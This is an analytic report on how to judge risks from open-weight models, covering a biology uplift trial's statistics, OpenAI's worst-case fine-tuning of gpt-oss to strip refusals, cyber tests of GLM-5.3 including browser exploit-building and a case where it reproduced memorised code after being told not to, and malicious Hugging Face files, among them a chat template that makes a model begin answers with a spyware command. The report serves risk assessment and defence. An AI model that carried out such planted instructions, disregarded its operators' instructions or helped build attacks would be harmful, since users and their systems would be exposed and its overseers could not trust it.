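| Assembling DNA (core) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

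Every interval includes no effect, but the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. That comparison deserves less weight than the one in the table because it excludes people who dropped out, which can upset the balance that random assignment created, and because the researchers did not adjust for making several comparisons.

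Other results also suggested that AI helped modestly. The AI group succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

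Opinions were a poor guide to AI's effect. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. During the trial, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, and they did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. They were also not average beginners, since half came from the biological sciences and those who took a reasoning test scored about 115, where the average is 100. But they worked alone, could not study at home and had at most 156 hours, limits that a determined attacker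 would not face. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' association, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. It had no authority over the design, and the advance registration and published analysis code left little room to adjust the result afterwards.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

A result is statistically significant if a gap that large would seldom arise by luck, conventionally less than 5% of the time. A study's result can fall short of significance because the model has no effect or because the study is too small to detect one. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

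Suppose that 5% of novices would complete a task without AI and 10% with it. For the conventional 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance standard and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The part in square brackets measures the chance variation in the two success rates, and the last part is the square of the difference between them. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. That test would need about 340 people per group, and their groups had 76 and 77.

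The researchers expected 18.8% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that gap. But the work proved far harder than they or their advisers had thought. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

These trials need many participants because success rates are low. Detecting a doubling from 30% to 60% would take only about 40 people per group. Studies of rare achievements will therefore tend to find "no significant difference" whether or not AI helps.

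The trial's interval is more informative than its verdict on whether AI helped. For the core tasks, the interval extends to an increase of 6.9 percentage points, so the data are compatible with AI having doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%. If the same ratio held among people who meant harm, there would be twice as many successes. The data are also compatible with AI having more than halved the rate. A defender of open models can fairly cite the trial against claims that mid-2025 AI turned beginners into virologists, but not as proof that it gave them no help.

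Critics of open release can also misuse uncertainty, by treating a harm that has not been ruled out as one that has been shown. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. That may have been sensible, since waiting for complete proof has its own risks, but the tests did not show that the models give such help.

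One response to low statistical power is to stop trying to increase it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which grew out of a pilot, argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes the way people work, because regulators do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision. But a developer about to publish weights does face one. Detailed descriptions can explain why a model helped or failed to help, but the developer also needs to know how much it helped.

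### Whether a 2025 result still holds in late 2026

The trial used closed models from mid-2025, and open models have since passed them. Even if open models trail closed ones by ten months, the longest estimate based on private tests, they reached that level by about the middle of 2026. The trial is therefore relevant to open weights, but it tested weaker models than people can now download.

Whether the study's result applies to better models depends on why AI helped so little. One possible reason is that people lacked tacit knowledge, the skill they acquire only by doing laboratory work. If so, a model that knows more biology may not help much more. The other possible reason is that the models gave bad advice, which better models should correct.

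There is good evidence that bad advice from the models contributed to this result. Hong and colleagues report that the models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and supplies, so although people with AI made their first requests for materials sooner, they did not get them right any more often. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent errors. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

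Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further, arguing that inexperience was never much of a barrier because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on hands-on skill. But very few people in either group finished all the core tasks. Both articles come from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats. It doesn't sell closed models, but its work depends on people taking those threats seriously.

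AI that automates lab work may eventually matter more than AI that gives advice. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents plan and run DNA experiments from ordinary written requests. People still had to build the lab, stock it and deal with some breakdowns, and its builders did not measure how much it would help a novice.

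The 2025 result probably understates how much the models of late 2026 can help a beginner. The size of the difference is unknown, because more accurate advice does not necessarily lead to finished laboratory work, and measuring it would take another laboratory trial.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A trial that compares AI with the internet measures what AI adds to a search engine. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it also wanted to know what the model would add to existing open models. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach what the company calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

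In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology problems and on searching the web. Their results show why testing only the released version is inadequate. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts' score.

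The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it led on that one by a single point. It was generally stronger than three rival open models, though often only slightly. It did clearly better than them on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and in tests run with SecureBio it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1-0528. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and OpenAI released the model.

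This comes closer to measuring marginal risk than any of the trials above, because it compares the new model with what people could already download and examines the weights in the form a capable attacker would use.

However, the comparison was uneven because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the rivals, which presumably could have improved too. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, erred on the side of caution. OpenAI found that without the harmful fine-tuning, gpt-oss had an open rival at or near its level on most tests.

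The study by Wallace and colleagues could also understate the danger. They acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so later attackers may get more dangerous capabilities out of the same weights. The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 was safe enough, and OpenAI made that judgement about its own product.

The largest omission from biology tests is the people who use the models. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models that beat experts on such tests did little to raise the completion rate, so a lead of a few points may make no practical difference. Models with equal scores can also differ in practice, because one may invent fewer facts than another.

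### Open models in the second half of 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 with the company's first open-weight model, contains a comparison of models and a small trial with people.

On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, all 13 open models in the comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the human expert reference score of 31%. Beam came first, but only one point separated the top five. On a virology test, GLM-5.2 led with 56.4% and Beam scored 52%, while experts scored 21.1%. Beam therefore seems to add very little to what people could already download, although the open models as a group scored well above the experts. The models were tested with their refusals in place. In another test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk requests, the second-highest rate, so harmful fine-tuning might change its results more than most.

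In the trial, 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a virus from a past pandemic. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with no other sources allowed. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group averaged 0.4. But eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

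Reflection AI acknowledges that the sample was tiny and that nobody checked the plans in a laboratory. It still concludes that neither model gives novices material help, which the trial cannot support. The trial had no internet-only group, so it did not measure the uplift from either model. If one person in a group of ten scores above zero, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The trial sensibly compared the new model with a leading open model, but it was far too small to tell the two apart. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

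Larger trials would not fully solve this problem. If 10% of novices could complete a task with existing open models and 12% could with a new one, detecting the difference would take about 3,800 people per group. No developer will run a trial that large before each release.

A more workable approach is for governments and developers to divide the testing. Governments could occasionally fund a large laboratory trial comparing people who use the best open models, with refusals removed, to people who use only the internet. The trial should include people with some biology training and count intermediate steps as well as finished work, so that success is common enough to measure. Developers would then compare each new model with those in the latest trial, putting equal effort into fine-tuning each one. If the new model scored about the same, the trial's estimate would be a reasonable guide to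 its uplift, but if it scored well above them, a new trial would be needed before the weights were released.

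## Judging cybersecurity claims: the case of GLM-5.3

Researchers can test a model's ability to hack more directly than its ability to help make biological weapons. The model can attack a real program on an isolated computer, and the testers can safely see whether the attack works. But a successful test covers only part of what a criminal would have to do. GLM-5.3, the open model that Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released in August 2026, is a good case for working out how much the tests leave out. At least five organisations tested it, and by October people were arguing about whether it had caused any harm.

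### A release delayed by two weeks

On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. After the two weeks, Z.ai published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. By then, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had publicly warned about open models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

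Z.ai published scores for two skills that people often confuse, recognising a flaw in a program and building an exploit. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner does not want. On CyberGym, which tests the first skill, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. On ExploitBench, which tests the second, GLM-5.3 was well behind, with 54.4% against 78.0%, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

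Even the first score overstates how easily a model finds new flaws, because the flaws in CyberGym are already known. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites CyberGym's creators, who report that manual checks of 759 program crashes confirmed nine new flaws. An attacker who can't tell which crashes reveal new flaws still has a lot of work to do.

### Where open models stood in July

Two government institutes had already tested the previous model, GLM-5.2, and their results provide a baseline for GLM-5.3. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates that leading open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

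The two ends of that range come from different tests. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to some that require a decade of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had the models break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts this second result less because it has only a few such networks. It also could not tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or lost track of what it was doing over a long task.

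The open models were also cheaper to run. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open but did not get as far. Lower prices let an attacker who needs only one success make more attempts.

AISI names two weaknesses in its method. Its simulated networks have no security staff responding to attacks, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that does well on them might do badly against a well-defended company. But AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that the July gap did not predict whether open models would soon match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

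The American testing centre, CAISI, agreed about GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI's tests included ExploitBench, which it describes as a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the faulty version and the fix, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for up to 16 abilities, from making the program crash to taking control of it. A score of 50% therefore means that the model earned half of the available points, not that half of its exploits fully worked.

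| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai |

Z.ai appears to have more than doubled its score in two months and nearly matched Mythos Preview, though the figures are only roughly comparable because CAISI and Z.ai ran the test differently. CAISI also switched off the filters around the closed models, so its scores for those models reflect more capability than an ordinary customer could get from them.

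Partial credit can also hide the most important difference between models, which is whether they can take full control of a program. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview did so for 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model in the standard version of the test did so for any. Because the other models still earned partial credit, their average scores made them look only somewhat worse than Mythos Preview.

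### What the testers of GLM-5.3 found

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues cite this finding in their 29 September report, which compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The two models performed almost equally well. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

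If each model had 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of them and Mythos Preview in 13.7%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about three points in GLM-5.3's favour to six points in Mythos Preview's favour, so the test does not establish which model is better. The interval would be wider if several attempts targeted the same flaw, because such attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

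An attacker can retry, so a 12% success rate per attempt understates the chance of eventual success. Ten independent attempts would give a more than 70% chance of at least one success. In practice, retrying helps less than this because some flaws are much harder to exploit than others.

This result bears on marginal risk. Most open releases give people abilities that customers of closed models already had, but Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. An open model that comes close to Mythos Preview gives similar abilities to people Anthropic had excluded. GPT-5.5 weakens this point somewhat because OpenAI had released it to the public, but customers had to use it with safeguards in place. Testers found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove them.

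The lag was also short, with Z.ai publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. So on exploit-building at least, the jump AISI had declined to extrapolate reached open models within AISI's range of four to seven months.

Epoch AI ran the most realistic test, because it used software that people had on their computers at the time. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes giving GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The model could use only information that was public when each version came out, including fixes that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded against all six. A person who opened a web page containing one of these attacks could have had files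 and saved passwords stolen.

Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the whole project cost more than $100,000, including building the test environment and running preliminary experiments. An attacker starting from nothing would face some of those additional costs, so a first exploit would cost somewhere between the two figures. An organised criminal group could easily afford either. A similar attempt on Chrome also cost Epoch about $100,000 but failed. Ament and colleagues find little reassurance in this, since better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded.

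The Firefox experiment still does not measure marginal risk. Measuring it would require knowing what the same attack would have cost with an older open model or a hired expert. Ament and colleagues say such attacks used to take considerable time and skill, or special access to leading models. This suggests that the saving is large, but they make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

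### A test the model could partly remember

Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several stages that depended on one another. The model completed three of them at least once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that this was Irregular's best result for any open model. Irregular had first seen progress of this kind in GPT-5.2, a closed model about eight months older. Counting an attack as completed after one success is a generous standard, because it shows that the model can complete the attack but not how often it fails, which would also matter to a criminal planning one.

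Irregular also found that the model remembered some of the code it was tested on, a problem that affects many other tests. Irregular had planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the code, sometimes for an early clue and sometimes only to confirm a flaw it had already found. A model that remembers the original program can notice what has changed. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw in real software has no clean original to compare it with, so a test like this can make a model look better at finding flaws than it is.

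The model broke no rules in those runs. The "cheating" in Pogorelec's title refers to separate tests, in which the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. This matters more to a company considering giving the model access to its systems than to someone estimating the risk of attacks, since a criminal can use the model's answer regardless of how the model got it.

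None of this shows that GLM-5.3 is harmless. Pogorelec adds that Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory in the same way, so memorisation may inflate the scores of both open and closed models without changing the gap between them much. All the Firefox versions in Epoch's experiment came out after Z.ai published the weights, so GLM-5.3 cannot have memorised the fixes. Policymakers should rely more on results from tests on software that is newer than the model.

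### From a working exploit to damage

By the end of October there was good evidence that an open model could build working exploits for current software. Several things have to happen before an exploit does damage.

- **Target.** The attacker needs victims who use the vulnerable software and have something worth stealing. Firefox has about 200 million users, but a gang that wants a ransom is looking for companies that can pay.
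- **Delivery.** The exploit has to reach those victims. In Epoch's experiment, it worked only on people who visited a particular web page.
- **Evasion.** The attacker has to avoid being noticed for long enough to find and take what is valuable. The simulated networks that AISI used do not test this.
- **Patching.** All of this has to happen before the victim installs a version in which the flaw is fixed.

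Regular patching means attackers have to keep paying for new exploits. Firefox now has a new version every week, so an attacker who always wanted a working exploit for the latest version would need about 52 a year, which would cost $52,000 at $1,000 each. That might deter an amateur, but a professional gang could treat it as an ordinary business expense. Defenders can also raise the cost suddenly by fixing a flaw that exploits rely on. The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch reported it.

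Raising the chance of getting a working exploit can make a whole attack much more likely to succeed, even though, as people who doubt the danger often point out, the exploit is only one step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting a working exploit for a given target, a 20% chance of delivering it and a 50% chance of going unnoticed, and that there is a 30% chance the target has not updated. Multiplying the four gives three successes per 1,000 targets. If a model raises the first chance to 90% and changes nothing else, the attacker succeeds against 27 per 1,000, nine times as many.

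The model would matter little if attackers had an easier route. If the same gang can already get into 50 of those 1,000 targets with stolen passwords, it may never bother with exploits, and the model would have almost no effect on the harm. So a critic has to show that a lack of exploits is holding back the attackers in question, which nobody has shown for most criminal groups.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects AI agents to change cybercrime by helping with many tasks at once and running privately, where no provider can watch them. He thinks exploits are the wrong thing to look for, because cybercrime is an economy with its own brokers, payment services and marketplaces, and no single task limits most of it. If a model raised each of the four chances in the example above by half, the overall success rate would rise about fivefold. Someone testing each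 step separately might find only four modest improvements and see no cause for alarm. Saxe's argument is therefore worth taking seriously, although it is a forecast about how criminals will work, not evidence that they have started to work that way.

### Lambert's argument of 6 October

If the tests cannot show how much damage to expect, the natural next step is to look for actual damage. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, did this on 6 October. He repeats the argument and then reconsiders it in a later post, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

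He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview seem frightening, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that there was little public sign that much had changed. He concluded that even if someone had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". He expected more security incidents in that case, but as an acceleration of an existing problem. He added that those who warned about open models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm and were "set up to be wrong".

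Checking whether a predicted disaster has happened is a fair way to test a warning about a release, but it works only if the warning was precise enough to be proved wrong. The warnings that Lambert cites were not. Anthropic, for example, wrote in April that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread. That statement includes no date or amount of harm, so no number of months without a disaster would contradict it. The vagueness is the fault of the people who gave the warning, but it means that Lambert had to supply part of the prediction he was testing.

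### What 39 quiet days can show

Z.ai's two-week delay puts the release of the weights at about 28 August, 39 days before Lambert's post. Suppose that nobody used GLM-5.3 for a serious attack in that time, and that the public would have heard if someone had. If such attacks happen independently of each other at a steady rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt). The highest rate that is still compatible with zero, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

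r = −ln(0.05) ÷ t ≈ 3.0 ÷ (39 ÷ 365) ≈ 28 attacks a year

If every serious attack becomes public, 39 days without a known one are compatible with a true rate of up to about 28 a year. If the public learns of only one attack in four, the limit rises to about 112.

The same formula shows which predictions the quiet period does provide evidence against. The table gives the chance of hearing about no attacks in 39 days for several true attack rates.

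| True rate of serious attacks | Chance of hearing of none if all become public | Chance if one in four becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| One a week | 0.4% | 25% |
| One a month | 28% | 73% |
| Four a year | 65% | 90% |
| One a year | 90% | 97% |

Anyone who had predicted a serious, publicly visible attack every week was almost certainly wrong, and Lambert was right to say so. But the evidence barely counted against a prediction of four a year, which could still be a grave problem, depending on the damage each attack does. Ruling out a rate above four a year with the same confidence would take nine months without an attack, even with perfect detection.

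The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant over time, which is unlikely. Criminals need time to hear about a new model, set it up and fit it into their work. The rate is probably lowest in the first weeks after a release, which are the weeks Lambert had to rely on.

Finally, attacks take time to become public, and one that happened on the thirtieth day could easily still be secret on the thirty-ninth. If an attack takes 30 days on average to be discovered, investigated and reported, only about the first nine days of the period provide useful evidence, and the limit rises to roughly 120 attacks a year.

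### Why misuse of open models is harder to see

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to run much of a spying campaign. It knew this because they were using its own service, where it could see their requests and close their accounts. Even so, it didn't report the campaign publicly until about two months after it noticed the activity in mid-September. With the same delay, no attack carried out with GLM-5.3 since its release would have been public by 6 October.

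If the same hackers had run an open model on their own machines, there would have been no such logs, and investigators would have had to start with evidence from the victims. They might have recovered the attackers' files or seized a server. If the attackers had instead rented the model from a hosting company, that company might have had records. But investigators would often find the damage without learning whether a model had helped cause it, or which one.

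This biases every public count of AI-enabled attacks. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open ones. If closed developers notice and report 40 of the attacks with their models, and investigators trace five of the attacks with open models, the public record shows 40 to 5. A defender of open models could cite those figures to claim that closed models are eight times as dangerous, though the example assumes the two are equally dangerous. A critic could just as wrongly multiply the five by an arbitrary number and call the result an estimate of hidden attacks.

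If hackers shut down a power grid or a national payment system, everyone would know about it the same day, even if no one could identify the model involved. The lack of any such event in the weeks after GLM-5.3's release is therefore decent evidence that the model did not immediately enable attacks on that scale. It is much weaker evidence that the model did not enable spying, which is meant to go unnoticed, or ordinary theft and extortion, which many victims prefer to keep quiet about.

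Policymakers could avoid part of the problem by using measures that do not depend on identifying the model, such as how soon attackers start to exploit a flaw after its fix is published. Security researchers can observe this with decoy servers, deliberately vulnerable machines that record attacks. A sharp fall in that time after an open release would suggest that something had changed, but it would be hard to tell how much was due to the release, because closed models improve over the same months.

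### The vulnerabilities of October 2026

Two weeks after Lambert's first post, so many serious flaws became public that people began to talk about "Black October". The best known were in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, and its maintainers issued emergency fixes on 21 October. Lambert also mentions flaws in GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code. To many people this looked like the harm critics of open models had predicted.

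The PHP flaws are poor evidence for that claim. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers found them during audits with closed models from OpenAI and Google, then reported them so that the maintainers could fix them. The episode shows that AI can now find dangerous flaws in software that much of the world depends on, but not that any open model did so. The same flaws would presumably have come to light in October 2026 even if Z.ai had never published any weights.

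A rise in reported flaws is an ambiguous sign. The flaws were already in the software before anyone reported them, and a fix makes the software safer for everyone who installs it. A record number of reports may mean that defenders are finally clearing a backlog. The Wall Street Journal had reported strain on security staff, which Lambert takes as a sign that the system was working. That seems a little too optimistic, because emergency repairs cost money and exhaust people even if no attack follows. But this strain came from the discovery of the flaws, and for PHP at least, open weights played no part in that discovery.

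Open models could matter more in the days after a fix is published, when attackers can study it. Epoch had just shown that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for Firefox, so attackers may be able to use open models to exploit flaws that defenders found with closed ones. In the PHP case, attackers moved quickly. By 26 October they had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, though nobody had reported mass attacks on real websites, as SC Media UK noted in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). A decoy server is unlikely to reveal whether those attackers used an open model, a closed one or none.

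News broke at the end of the month that hackers were suspected of stealing billions from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Lambert mentions it but warns against reading much into it, because the industry has a long history of such thefts. He is right to be careful, because a large theft two months after a release is equally consistent with the release having caused it and with the pattern of thefts that began before any such model existed.

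### Lambert's partial retreat

On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his earlier argument but added, "I'm nervous about it." He said he was not a cybersecurity expert and should have explained what he meant by "fine". He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works, and he gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had spoken soberly of a new period of instability. He thought "fine" was still a suitable word for people who already expected AI to bring difficulties, but too mild for anyone else.

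He also looked at Epoch's Firefox experiment and pointed out how many things have to go right for an attacker after the exploit works. He still believed that open models provide some balance between attackers and defenders.

Very little of what had happened since 6 October bore on his original claim. The PHP flaws came from closed models, the Binance theft had no known link to AI, and the Firefox exploits were an experiment. Epoch's result did justify some change in his view, because it showed that an open model could do more against current software than most earlier tests had established. But 39 quiet days were too few to show that open models were safe, and one alarming month was no better as evidence that they were dangerous, because nobody had tied the alarms to an open model. He was more confident in his first post than the evidence allowed, and the nervousness he expressed in the second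 would have been appropriate in both.

### When someone traces an attack to an open model

Investigators will eventually attribute a serious attack to a particular open model, and people will cite the case as proof. A policymaker should find it persuasive only if it provides answers to three questions.

Model files on a seized computer and a hosting company's records are strong evidence of which model the attackers used. The style of the attackers' code is weak evidence, because models learn from much the same material and from each other's output. Attackers can also rename a model or fine-tune it until it no longer resembles the original.

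A useful report of an attack involving the model would record which steps the model carried out, how often it failed and how much people had to do themselves. An attacker's use of the model to translate emails, for example, does not show that it can break into a network.

The hardest of the three questions to answer is what the attackers would have done without the model. If they had an older open model that could do the same work, or a closed one whose safeguards they could get around, the release may have changed only which tool they picked. News reports on an attack will rarely address this. A government that investigates attacks could routinely have testers repeat the model's part of the work with the best open model from before the release. If the older model fails at a step that the new one completed, the release probably made that step possible.

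## Judging recorded harm: malicious files and abusive image models on model hubs

Investigators can rarely tell whether a hacker used an open model, but they can search the websites where people share models. Hugging Face, the largest of these model hubs, had about 3.3 million public repositories (folders that each hold one model's files) in November 2026. Searches have found anywhere from two to more than 50,000 dangerous models there, depending on who searched and what they looked for.

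Some of the confusion comes from the term "malicious model", which can mean either a file that attacks the person who opens it, for example by stealing passwords, or a model that produces abusive material at its user's request, such as sexual images of a woman who never agreed to them.

Some people also use the phrase for language models modified not to refuse requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" in July. That count is evidence of how easy such models are to find, but it doesn't measure how people have used them.

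### How opening a model can run an attacker's code

Some model files can harm a computer because of how they store the weights, although the weights themselves are numbers and harmless to read. Many models use pickle, a format the programming language Python uses to save data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and the computer carries them out as it reads the file. These instructions can call almost any function on the computer, including one that runs commands.

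JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes a typical attack from early 2024. A user called baller423 uploaded a model to the site. Loading the model was enough to make the victim's computer connect to a remote server and run commands sent from it, which is known as a reverse shell.

Hugging Face developed a safer format, Safetensors, which holds a model's weights and a description of how they are arranged, but no instructions for a computer to run. According to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, its loader also rejects any file with extra bytes after the weights, so an attacker can't hide a program at the end.

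Developers seem to be moving away from the pickle file format. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, found that more than 55% of the models on Hugging Face used pickle or a closely related format. *DITTO* (2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. The second figure covers only new and popular models, which probably explains some of the drop.

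A safe format protects only the file that holds the weights. Some models come with their own code, which runs if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, call this a critical security concern. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports a flaw in Hugging Face's software that let a model's configuration file run code even with the setting off.

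Attackers have also used GGUF, a format popular with people who run models at home, which Zhao and colleagues had listed as secure in 2024. A GGUF file includes a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation before the model reads it. In November 2026 Düzgün found two models with Windows spyware hidden after the weights. Their templates included an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the spyware. As ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out, loading the model does not start the spyware by itself. The user has to copy the command and run it.

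### What the scans found

In 2024, the security company JFrog said it had found about 100 models with harmful code, but it did not say how many it had searched. It said most such code came from researchers or bug bounty hunters trying to prove they could run something on another person's machine. One model, for instance, opened the calculator. According to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, JFrog described only ten of the 100 as "truly malicious".

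Zhao and colleagues scanned 705,991 models and found 91 malicious ones, including proofs of concept. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed. These also looked like proofs of concept, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of hearing about them.

Two months later, Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reported a far larger number, 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The company had scanned 1.41 million repositories in partnership with Hugging Face.

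*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports the newest academic scan. Ali and Case ran each model on an isolated computer and recorded what it did, whereas most scanners read a file and look for suspicious functions. Among 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, they confirmed 41 as malicious and classed two of those as real-world malware. By 19 August, they had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two pieces of real-world malware.

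| Scan | Searched | What the scan counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, 2024 | Not stated | Harmful code | About 100 | Unknown |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 models | Malicious, including proofs of concept | 91 | 1 in 7,758 |
| ReversingLabs, 2025 | Not stated | Malicious, apparently proofs of concept | 2 | Unknown |
| Protect AI, 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | "Unsafe/suspicious" | 51,700 | 1 in 27 |
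| Ali and Case, spring 2026 | 105,000 models | Confirmed malicious | 41 | 1 in 2,561 |
| Ali and Case, spring 2026 | 105,000 models | Real-world malware | 2 | 1 in 52,500 |
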